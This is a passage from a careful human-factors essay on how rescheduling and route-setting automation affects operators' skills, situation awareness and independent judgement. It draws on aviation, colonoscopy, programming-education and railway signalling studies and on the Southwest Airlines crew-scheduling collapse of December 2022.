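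Operators' knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They understand or remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Losing track of the current state of the process is a different problem, because it can happen within a single shift to an operator whose skills are intact.

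Bainbridge also expected the damage to show up late, because former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day with experience that later generations would not have. Most of the dispatchers who now check ADA-PMB's recommendations presumably learned the job without it, so their results are poor evidence of how well dispatchers trained with it would check the same advice.

### How well the argument fits rescheduling

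Bainbridge's first step needs some adjustment, because an optimiser also handles hard cases, since it can compare far more train orders than any dispatcher. Dispatchers still handle cases that depend on facts the software lacks, such as the last bus in the earlier example, and cases in which ADA-PMB finds no plan good enough to pass on. The latter probably arise most often when many trains are in conflict. If the software fails altogether, dispatchers have to handle every case.

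The third step, that taking over requires skill, is hard to dispute for an aircraft in flight. It is less clear for railways, because trains can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Stopping trains on a busy railway is simple but not cheap, because stopped trains block the track for others and somebody still has to work out how to get them all moving again.

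Step four is the most doubtful because it relies on routine cases preparing people for rare ones, which they do only in part. A dispatcher who resolves ordinary conflicts on a single-track line learns how long a regional train takes to clear the section, which stations have a second platform track and how quickly the signal setter responds. This knowledge helps when a fallen tree closes the main line, but it doesn't cover which trains to cancel or how to divide the rest between two diversions. Bainbridge herself says that practice in recognising known faults does not prepare operators for unknown ones. Dispatchers were probably never fully ready for the rarest disruptions, and automation makes them less ready.

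Whether automation ends the practice, as step five claims, depends on how people work with it. Automatic Route Setting can resolve a conflict before the signaller has thought about it. With ADA-PMB, the dispatcher still reads about every conflict and telephones the signal setter, but this may not be enough to maintain skill. Bainbridge argues that operators who follow advice act more slowly and less fluently than those who work out the steps themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

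If the argument holds, more reliable software makes the training problem worse, because operators gain experience from handling alarms and get hardly any when the system almost never fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### What airline pilots forget

Some skills fade much faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had originally learned these skills well. But they were significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations. Aviation rules reflect this difference. Pilots may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying,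 but may fly on instruments after no more than six months without flying.

Airline pilots have a different problem, because they fly regularly but with the automation on. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a full simulator, the pilots flew some stretches without the autopilot or the flight director, which calculates the control movements a pilot should make. On other stretches, they navigated by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that tracks the aircraft's position and steps through the route. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail.

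| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keep to the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Keep to the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

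Most of the pilots still handled the aircraft well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by beacon without the computer's route as a reference, and only one completed that part of the test without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next.

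The pilots had similar trouble with the failed instruments. All 16 said aloud that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the eleven who checked also strayed. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures, which would fit Bainbridge's doubts about practising known faults.

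A dispatcher's work is mostly keeping track of trains, anticipating what they will do next and noticing when the information on the screen cannot be right. Very little of it resembles steering. If dispatchers lose skills in the same order as pilots, they will lose the ones most central to their job first.

The experiment cannot show how much the pilots had forgotten, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for them and no comparison group that flew without automation. Some of the tasks are hard for anyone. For example, the airspeed readings failed on every instrument in the cockpit, so there was no correct reading to find. The 1971 experiment is better evidence of forgetting, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether.

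Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 per cent of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, so mind-wandering statistically accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in errors. Pilots who closely monitor the automation may keep their skills sharper, but some pilots may also be less attentive with or without automation.

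*Flying the Needles* (2016), however, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor skills. Casner and colleagues also report some rustiness, so the two results may differ mainly in what the researchers counted as an error.

### Doctors who find less without AI

A study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, seems to show experts losing a skill within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Its main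 measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

That share fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

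But the AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. These diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra workload may have caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). That is possible, but the study counts only diagnostic examinations, so if the extra ones replaced screening appointments, the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less.

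A more serious concern is that the patients changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 per cent of younger ones. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The records do not give the reason for the examination for 37 per cent of the patients.

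When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before its introduction, although the difference may be due to chance. This is puzzling because AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in earlier randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit, because regular use of AI had already made the doctors worse without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

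Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had been practising for 27.6 years on average and still did nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI, so their skill is unlikely to have disappeared in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. They use this to rule out other changes over time, but it counts equally against deskilling. They also suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it, which is easier to believe over such a short period. A dispatcher who had lost motivation in this way would need a reason to look harder, and retraining would not address that.

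### Newcomers who never learn the work

Never-skilling is easier to study in a randomised experiment than deskilling, because researchers can choose a skill that no participant has learned yet. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The study was part of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, based on the language model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution.

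Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had been given the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI's work. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. Programmers without it ran into more errors, with a median of three against one, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them.

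How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use among the participants.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
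| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These differences are suggestive at best, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious or capable participants may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The random assignment supports only the comparison between having the assistant and not having it.

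Some participants pasted the assistant's code and others typed it out by hand, which took longer, but their quiz scores did not differ noticeably. Typing out a solution did not seem to teach them anything. A trainee dispatcher who reads a recommendation from ADA-PMB and passes it on by telephone may learn just as little, even after doing so many times a day.

The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results do not show whether the gap would have closed over months of work. The participants also had no job that depended on knowing Trio, so they had less reason to learn it than a trainee dispatcher who expects to take an examination and work a night shift alone.

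Other experiments suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked on logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without AI again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. (Weaker participants may have asked more, which would partly explain this result.) *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), a study of students learning to program, found that they learned less when they used a language model instead of doing the exercises themselves.

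Employers cannot see lost skill in the finished work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Two users can submit equally good AI-assisted solutions even if one has used the AI to practise more and the other to avoid practising. Yao finds signs that supervised competitions that ban AI admit the first kind of user and exclude the second. The data are observational, but it is plausible that on railways, too, a trainee's record of good decisions with the assistant on is weak evidence of skill, and that an examination with the assistant off would be much better evidence.

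Control rooms already record a great deal, but little of it measures operators' skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on AI and learning. The largest datasets cover millions of interactions but do not include what people learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Teaching software that logs every step of a student's work can track skill well because it was designed to do so. To track dispatchers' skill, a railway would need to log more than accepted recommendations, such as how dispatchers resolve occasional conflicts without the system's help.

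### Skills that a railway could let go

As the interlocking example showed, a railway can let operators lose a skill if they don't need it to check the system or take over from it. Shen and Tamkin applied a similar test when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but kept questions on reading code and finding errors.

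Even when automation rarely fails, operators may still need the skill it replaced in order to notice mistakes. A pilot who cannot keep track of the aircraft's position without the flight management computer, for example, will struggle to notice when somebody has entered the wrong route. The computer's reliability is therefore not enough reason for pilots to give up navigating by beacon. A train dispatcher could safely forget how to draw a time-distance graph by hand, but still needs to read one well enough to see that a plan makes two trains meet where there is only one track.

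A railway that accepts some loss of skill because better software leaves fewer cases to mishandle may have fewer mistakes overall but a larger number of severe ones. Suppose the software leaves dispatchers 100 conflicts a year, 90 mild and 10 severe, and well-practised dispatchers mishandle a tenth of each kind, making 9 mild mistakes and 1 severe one. Better software then resolves the 90 mild conflicts as well, and the dispatchers, now badly out of practice, mishandle half of the 10 severe ones. Total mistakes fall from 10 to 5, but severe mistakes rise from 1 to 5.

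Let a mild mistake cost *m* and a severe one *S*. The better software makes the year worse overall if

5*S* > *S* + 9*m*,

that is, if a severe mistake costs more than 2.25 times as much as a mild one. In rescheduling it could easily cost fifty times as much, given that a bad decision in a major disruption can strand thousands of people. With these figures, then, the railway should keep the mild cases in human hands or replace the practice they gave. The weak point is the assumption that dispatchers out of practice mishandle half of the severe cases. If they mishandled only 15 per cent, the break-even ratio would be 18, and no study described here measured the real figure.

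### Manual work and simulators

Bainbridge's first remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. ADA-PMB would make this easy, since a dispatcher only has to close the recommendations window. A signaller using Automatic Route Setting would have to switch it off for part of the area and set the routes by hand. Passengers are worse off whenever the manual plan is worse than the automated one. A cautious manager would therefore schedule the practice for quiet hours, when dispatchers meet only the easy conflicts.

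The evidence that manual practice preserves skill is mixed. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of navigation and fault diagnosis, and the 1971 results support this. They also warn that flying by hand while following the flight director probably does not maintain pilots' scanning skills, because the pilot only carries out what the flight director has calculated. The colonoscopy results are less encouraging. If AI caused the drop in detection, it did so among doctors who worked without AI nearly half of the time, far more manual work than any railway is likely to schedule.

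Where practice on the live system is impractical, Bainbridge recommends simulators. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To teach operators to recognise faults that only become apparent over time, a simulator has to show the process changing. Dispatchers need this more than a realistic copy of the desk, because a plan that looks sensible at first can block a junction twenty minutes later.

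Railways also have plenty of material, because every past disruption could become an exercise. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants trainers to use rare events that the trainees do not know about, so that they practise working out a problem from the information in front of them. She finds it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Written procedures for a blocked line are useful, but an exercise that only tests whether dispatchers follow them would not prepare anyone for a blockage the procedures do not cover.

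Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her criticism to the standard remedies, including training, which can also make a problem bigger. The airline pilots who had practised instrument failures may be an example. They were no better at handling failures in general, yet an airline could count their sessions as preparation for such failures. Better programmes have been proposed, for example in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), but a proposal doesn't show that a programme works. A railway could find out whether its simulator sessions work by giving half of its dispatchers extra sessions and then testing all of them on a disruption they had not seen before.

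### Software that teaches

A more hopeful reply is that the software itself could keep operators skilled. In the AI4REALNET research project, Mussi and colleagues describe co-learning, in which people and AI continuously learn from each other and improve their joint performance. Operators would learn about both the task and the AI's behaviour through feedback and experiment, and the AI would learn from operators' feedback. The joint arrangement described earlier, in which dispatchers can test their own plans against the software's, would give them chances to learn this way. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real-world examples of such systems are still limited, so co-learning is mostly a design goal for now.

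Evidence that AI can teach comes from education. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to one of three AI systems: an ordinary assistant that could give complete solutions, a tutor that could not, and a system with the same restriction as the tutor plus a workbench where learners could write, run and correct their own code. Learners with the workbench improved most on both courses, one of which was for more able learners. This fits Shen and Tamkin's idea that people learn by fixing their own errors. But each group had only 7 to 11 people on each course. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show that any of the systems beats ordinary practice.

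A dispatching assistant built on this model would hold back its plan until the dispatcher had tried to make one. Busy dispatchers have no time for that, so the teaching would have to take place in quiet periods or after the shift, using recordings of the day's traffic. It would also have to start early, because an assistant that learns from dispatchers' corrections would learn least from those who could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

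## Why taking over in a disruption is hard

A dispatcher whose skills are intact can still be unready to take over from the software. Besides knowing how to solve a rescheduling problem, she needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. Skills usually fade over months, but she can lose track of the traffic in a single quiet hour because the software has been handling it.

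### The out-of-the-loop problem

Suppose two equally experienced signallers control similar stretches of single-track railway. One sets every route by hand, and the other uses Automatic Route Setting (ARS). On each stretch, a set of points fails ahead of a freight train waiting in a passing loop. The first signaller put the train there herself to let an express past, and she planned to release it after the next regional train. The second can see the train in the loop, but he may not know why ARS held it, how long it has waited or which train was due to go next. He can find out most of this, but he then has to make a plan from scratch, while the first signaller only has to change the one she already has.

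Signallers who set routes by hand have to check each train's position, delay and path, but those who supervise ARS can skip most of these checks, usually without anything going wrong. In an experiment by Röttger, Bali and Manzey, which Balfe and colleagues cite, operators looked up information less often when they had more automated support.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave the standard account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They define the problem as automation leaving operators less able to take over manually when it fails, and attribute it to a possible loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness. In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control people had kept strongly affected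 how much awareness they lost.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance and changes in the feedback that operators receive, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing of information. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) instead describes the problem as a deterioration of attention. Telling signallers to watch the screen more closely might be enough if inattention were the whole problem, but a signaller who processes information passively can watch it all day and still be out of the loop.

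In a presentation, Endsley distinguishes the difficulty of detecting that the system has failed from that of understanding what state it is in. In many railway disruptions, detection is easy because a driver or a member of station staff reports the blocked line. Understanding is harder because the signaller has to find out where every affected train is, what its driver expects, and which routes the machine has already set.

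This takes time that the operator may not have. An operator who is out of the loop has to spend part of the time before a decision is due on rebuilding the picture:

time left to choose = time to deadline − time to act − time to rebuild the picture.

The grid engineer in the earlier example has 5 minutes to decide. If she needs 3 minutes to work out what the software has been doing, she has 2 left to compare remedies. If she needs 6, she will understand the problem too late to change the power station's output.

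Planning software can reduce operators' situation awareness even when it works correctly. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people either planned a path themselves or received one from the system. They performed better with the automatic path, but their situation awareness was significantly lower. Path planning is closer to rescheduling than many laboratory tasks are, because the software produces a plan in both cases.

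Rescheduling software also usually keeps running when it reaches its limits. According to Balfe and colleagues, signallers cannot rely on ARS to make the right decisions during disruption, because its algorithms do not cover every circumstance and the timetable may have changed since engineers designed them. ARS still sets routes, so the signaller has to work out a plan for the blocked line and also stop ARS from sending trains into it.

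### Does more automation make failures worse?

The best-known study of how the degree of automation affects performance, both when the system works and when it fails, is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given step or also takes on later steps, such as choosing and carrying out an action. The researchers expected a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. More automation should improve performance while the system works and worsen it when the system fails.

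Few of the original experimenters reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every step up goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no relation. They then averaged the tau values across experiments.

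| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the expected direction. They measure how consistently the results followed the degree of automation, not the size of the differences, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34 per cent worse. The method also treats every statistically non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment could miss a real effect and count as evidence of no effect.

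The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared systems which only analyse information with systems which also choose an action. The average for performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they lose more awareness when a system chooses for them. That would be a problem for tools like ADA-PMB, which recommend what to do. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not test how people performed by hand after a breakdown. The boundary between analysing information and choosing actions is therefore worth investigating, but this evidence is too thin to support a design rule.

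A larger experiment has since found a similar drawback. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would come too close. In both groups, the automation dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

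This fits the idea of passive processing, since the students with highlighting had been judging conflicts throughout. But both groups had a reason to stay alert, because the automation missed one conflict in five. A signaller whose software fails once a month might respond much more slowly than either group.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. They resolved more when their trust was above average, although in an earlier experiment by the same group, responses slowed as trust rose. A control room that used such ratings to predict when an operator would struggle could therefore easily be wrong.

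### Results from professional operators

Students with a few hours' training may behave differently from people who have done a job for years. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested how people performed by hand after the automation failed. In that study, the degree of automation made no significant difference to any of the measures.

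Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea with licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and their performance after a failure did not get significantly worse. If the result holds for control rooms in general, much of the concern about operators being out of the loop comes from research on beginners.

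Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend the original finding. They object that the failure was in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve did not close, but the computerised procedures helping the crew kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their handling of a faulty valve, but that is little evidence of what would happen if the software itself broke down or suggested a wrong step.

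They also object that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real decline in performance. The operators' own ratings suggested more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

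The objection about the valve is right, but it makes the experiment more useful for rescheduling. A blocked platform is like the stuck valve because the fault is in the railway and the software still runs. Such faults must be far more common than software breakdowns. The nuclear result gives some reason to hope that automation helps skilled people in these cases, provided it can still deal with the situation. It gives no such hope when the software has stopped or is still making plans for a station whose tracks have changed. Wickens and colleagues regard the effect of more automation in real workplaces as an open question, which seems fair given how few professionals have been tested.

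### Six signallers and a closed platform

In the most relevant railway experiment, Balfe and colleagues compared ARS, auto-routes (paths that the signaller fixes in advance) and manual route setting. The participants were six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They worked in the box's training simulator, on an area and timetable they handled every day.

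Each signaller completed a 30-minute session at each level of automation, and the order of the sessions varied. After 15 minutes of normal running, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signaller then had to route trains around it and deal with the delays. Every two minutes he rated his workload on a nine-point scale designed for signalling. An observer recorded what he was doing, classing monitoring as active when he sat up and watched the screens and passive when he sat back. The simulator scored the session by comparing the trains with the timetable.

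| | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Mean workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Increase | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.92 |
| Passive monitoring per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |
| Performance score for the whole session | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |

After the platform closed, workload rose most steeply with ARS. Signallers who had been sitting back much of the time suddenly had to protect the platform and route trains by hand. Balfe and colleagues suggest the steep rise may reflect the mental effort of getting back into the task and regaining situation awareness. Active monitoring with ARS also rose, to about the same level as in the other two conditions.

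Workload rose most steeply when signallers used ARS, but they rated it lower after the closure (3.69) than they rated manual control before anything had gone wrong (4.40). ARS was still setting routes in the rest of the area, which left them freer to deal with the platform. Their performance scores with ARS were also the highest on average and the most consistent.

Auto-routes performed nearly as well as ARS. The difference was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. With auto-routes, workload rose only about as much as it did with manual control. Auto-routes leave the signaller to decide where trains go, so this is some evidence that a railway can automate much of the routine action while keeping people involved in planning.

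The signallers also steered ARS with reminders, which are electronic blocks placed on a signal or a piece of track to stop anyone from setting a route there. Reminders are mainly for safety, but Balfe and colleagues explain that signallers commonly use them to force ARS to do what they want. The signallers could not edit its plan, so they blocked the routes they did not want it to take. They spent far more time on reminders with ARS than in the other two conditions, although the closed platform needed protection in all three.

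The experiment leaves the main question about taking over unanswered. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, partly because no validated method existed for signalling. They suggest that the signallers were regaining it, which is plausible, but ratings would also have risen if the signallers simply had more to do. The researcher announced the closure, so the signallers did not have to notice it themselves. ARS stayed on throughout, so the experiment tested a disruption with working automation rather than an automation failure.

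Another weakness is that a single performance score covers both halves of the session. If the score were an average of the two halves, a signaller who scored 96 per cent before the closure and 73.6 after it would get 84.8 per cent, the same as one who scored 84.8 throughout. ARS could therefore have been excellent in the calm half and worse than manual control in the disrupted half, and readers couldn't tell from the score. Manual control may also have scored low because setting every route takes time, rather than because signallers made poorer decisions.

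Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that six participants is a small sample. Fifteen minutes also gave participants little time to lose track of familiar traffic. The researchers minimised telephone calls to avoid obscuring the effect of automation. In the same group's earlier interviews and observations, signallers had reported that automation did not reduce their workload during disruption. Real disruptions involve a lot of talking to drivers, stations and other signallers, which may explain why the simulator gave a more favourable result.

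### When the organisation cannot go back

An operator may have the necessary skill, know where every train is, and still be unable to take over because there is too much work for one person. The organisation becomes dependent on automation in this way when managers set traffic and staffing at levels people can handle with the automation running.

Suppose a signaller can handle 20 trains an hour by hand and 40 with automatic route setting. Two signallers used to share an area with 40 trains an hour. After the railway installs the automation, one signaller can run the whole area, and the other retires or moves to another post. If the automation stops, the remaining signaller can handle only 20 trains an hour, and the other 20 have to wait. Practice might raise 20 to 23, but not to 40. The railway could call in a colleague if it still employs one who knows the area, but if the colleague takes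 an hour to arrive, about 20 trains will already be waiting.

The low workload ratings with ARS, a mean of 1.77 on a nine-point scale, may not be a good reason to merge areas in this way. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues asked 13 German signallers to rate their workload against a marked ideal level after 15 minutes of routine work. Workload was lower with automatic route setting but close to the ideal, so the signallers did not consider themselves greatly underworked even when nothing had gone wrong.

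Spare time is also useful because it lets a signaller keep up with the traffic and absorb the sudden rise in work when a platform closes. A manager who fills that time with more trains gains efficiency every day but loses a reserve that is needed only occasionally. Each merger of areas may look sensible when the automation has been reliable for years, but reversing one is slow because the railway has to recruit signallers and teach them the area. Balfe and colleagues could recruit only six participants because the signal box was short of staff, so it probably also had few people to call on in an emergency.

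Organisational dependence can be worth accepting if the railway has a fallback that its present staff can carry out. Automation may let a railway run more trains than it could find staff to control by hand, and passengers would lose far more from a permanently thinner timetable than from a few bad days. The fallback need not preserve the full timetable. A plan to cancel every second train within ten minutes would help the signaller in the example more than an instruction to take manual control.

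### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Airlines have to reschedule crews as well as aircraft. Every flight needs pilots and cabin crew who are in the right city, hold the right qualifications and have not reached the legal limit on their working hours. If one flight is cancelled, its crew may be missing from three others later in the day.

In late December 2022, a severe winter storm disrupted flights across much of the United States. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest Airlines did not. It cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation. Southwest's software for reassigning crews could not keep up with the cancellations, so schedulers tried to match crews with aircraft by hand. CNN reported at the time that Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers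 would get close to a solution, and then another disruption would force them to start again.

A simple model shows why this can happen even to highly competent schedulers. Suppose that new disruptions arrive at random, on average every *m* hours, that a complete repair of the schedule takes *T* hours, and that any disruption in the meantime spoils the repair. The chance of finishing in time is then

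*P* = e^(−*T*/*m*).

If disruptions come at random, every 5 hours on average, software that repairs the schedule in 15 minutes has a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the next one. People who need 10 hours for the same repair have a 14 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and real schedulers can save part of their work, but the model shows that a slow manual fallback can fail altogether where a fast one would succeed.

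Southwest eventually cut its schedule to about a third for several days and returned to near-normal operation on 30 December. Such a large cut may help by shortening the repair and making disruptions less frequent. In the model, if repair time and the frequency of disruptions both fall to a third, the chance of finishing the repair before the next disruption rises from 14 to 80 per cent.

People disagree about what caused Southwest's crew schedule to collapse. The department fined the airline $140 million in December 2023 for poor customer assistance, late flight information and slow refunds, but its order did not settle the cause. At a Senate hearing in February 2023, Watterson blamed the airline's preparation for winter weather. Ice and extreme cold had slowed work on the ground, especially at Denver and Chicago, where Southwest had large operations, and caused a wave of last-minute cancellations.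 Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, blamed outdated scheduling technology and procedures, which the union had warned about for years. Both had an interest in their explanations, since Watterson was defending the company's management and the union was negotiating a new contract with the company.

The storm started the disruption, but the structure of Southwest's network better explains why the airline took so much longer to recover than its competitors, although some of them had less traffic at the worst-affected airports. Many large American airlines send most aircraft and crews out from a few hubs and back again, so a hub has spare crews and a problem on one route can stay on that route. Southwest's aircraft and crews more often travel through a series of cities. A cancellation in Denver can therefore leave a city with no storm short of a crew, and the missing crews are scattered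 across the country.

The age of the software also partly explains the failure. Southwest's executives said that the crew system had worked as designed, but was built to repair current and future flights, not to work back through a mass of assignments that had already broken down. Newer software might have coped with that storm. But staff still could not have repaired the airline's schedule by hand, so a large enough storm would have caused the same failure.

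These explanations are compatible, and nobody can say how much each contributed, because no other airline faced the same storm with the same network and different software. The case is fairly strong evidence that Southwest depended on its crew software, since manual work failed for days until the airline cut most of its flights. It is not evidence that schedulers had lost their skill or were out of the loop, because they may have understood what was wrong and still had too many crews to place.

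A railway could test for the same weakness before a storm by switching the assistant off in a simulator. It could staff the exercise with the people who would actually be on shift and add trains until delays began to grow. If the staff lost control at half the normal timetable, managers would know how many trains to cancel and could decide in advance which ones.

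## How a recommended plan affects the operator's own judgement

A dispatcher may judge a plan differently because the software has recommended it. The recommendation may show her an option she would have missed, but it may also keep her from looking for other options or noticing a weakness in the recommended plan.

### What makes a judgement independent

An operator's judgement is independent if different evidence would have changed it, whatever the software recommended. In the earlier example, the software recommends sending a late express ahead of a regional train whose passengers need the last bus. One dispatcher looks up the bus, learns that it is leaving twenty minutes late tonight, and sends the express first. She agrees with the software, but her judgement is independent because she would have held the express if the bus had been on time. Another dispatcher also sends the express first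 but never considers the bus, so nothing about it could have changed his decision.

The words "whatever the machine said" are needed because the software's recommendations also vary with the evidence. If the trains were in different positions, the software might recommend sending the regional train first, and a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation would send it first. His decisions would follow the evidence, but only the part the software uses. A dispatcher who rejects every recommendation on principle is no more independent, because the recommendation still determines what she does.

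Independent judgement is a matter of degree, and a dispatcher who weighs all the evidence for herself can still choose badly. She can also use the software's advice and still judge for herself, for example if a recommendation reminds her of a passing loop and she then checks whether the freight train fits into it.

A railway that keeps a dispatcher in the decision usually wants a second check on the software, and the value of that check depends on the dispatcher judging independently. Suppose each conflict has two possible solutions, and the software picks the wrong one in 10 of 100 conflicts while a dispatcher working alone does so in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2 conflicts and both are right in 72. They therefore agree in 74 conflicts and are wrong in 2 of those, or 2.7 per cent.

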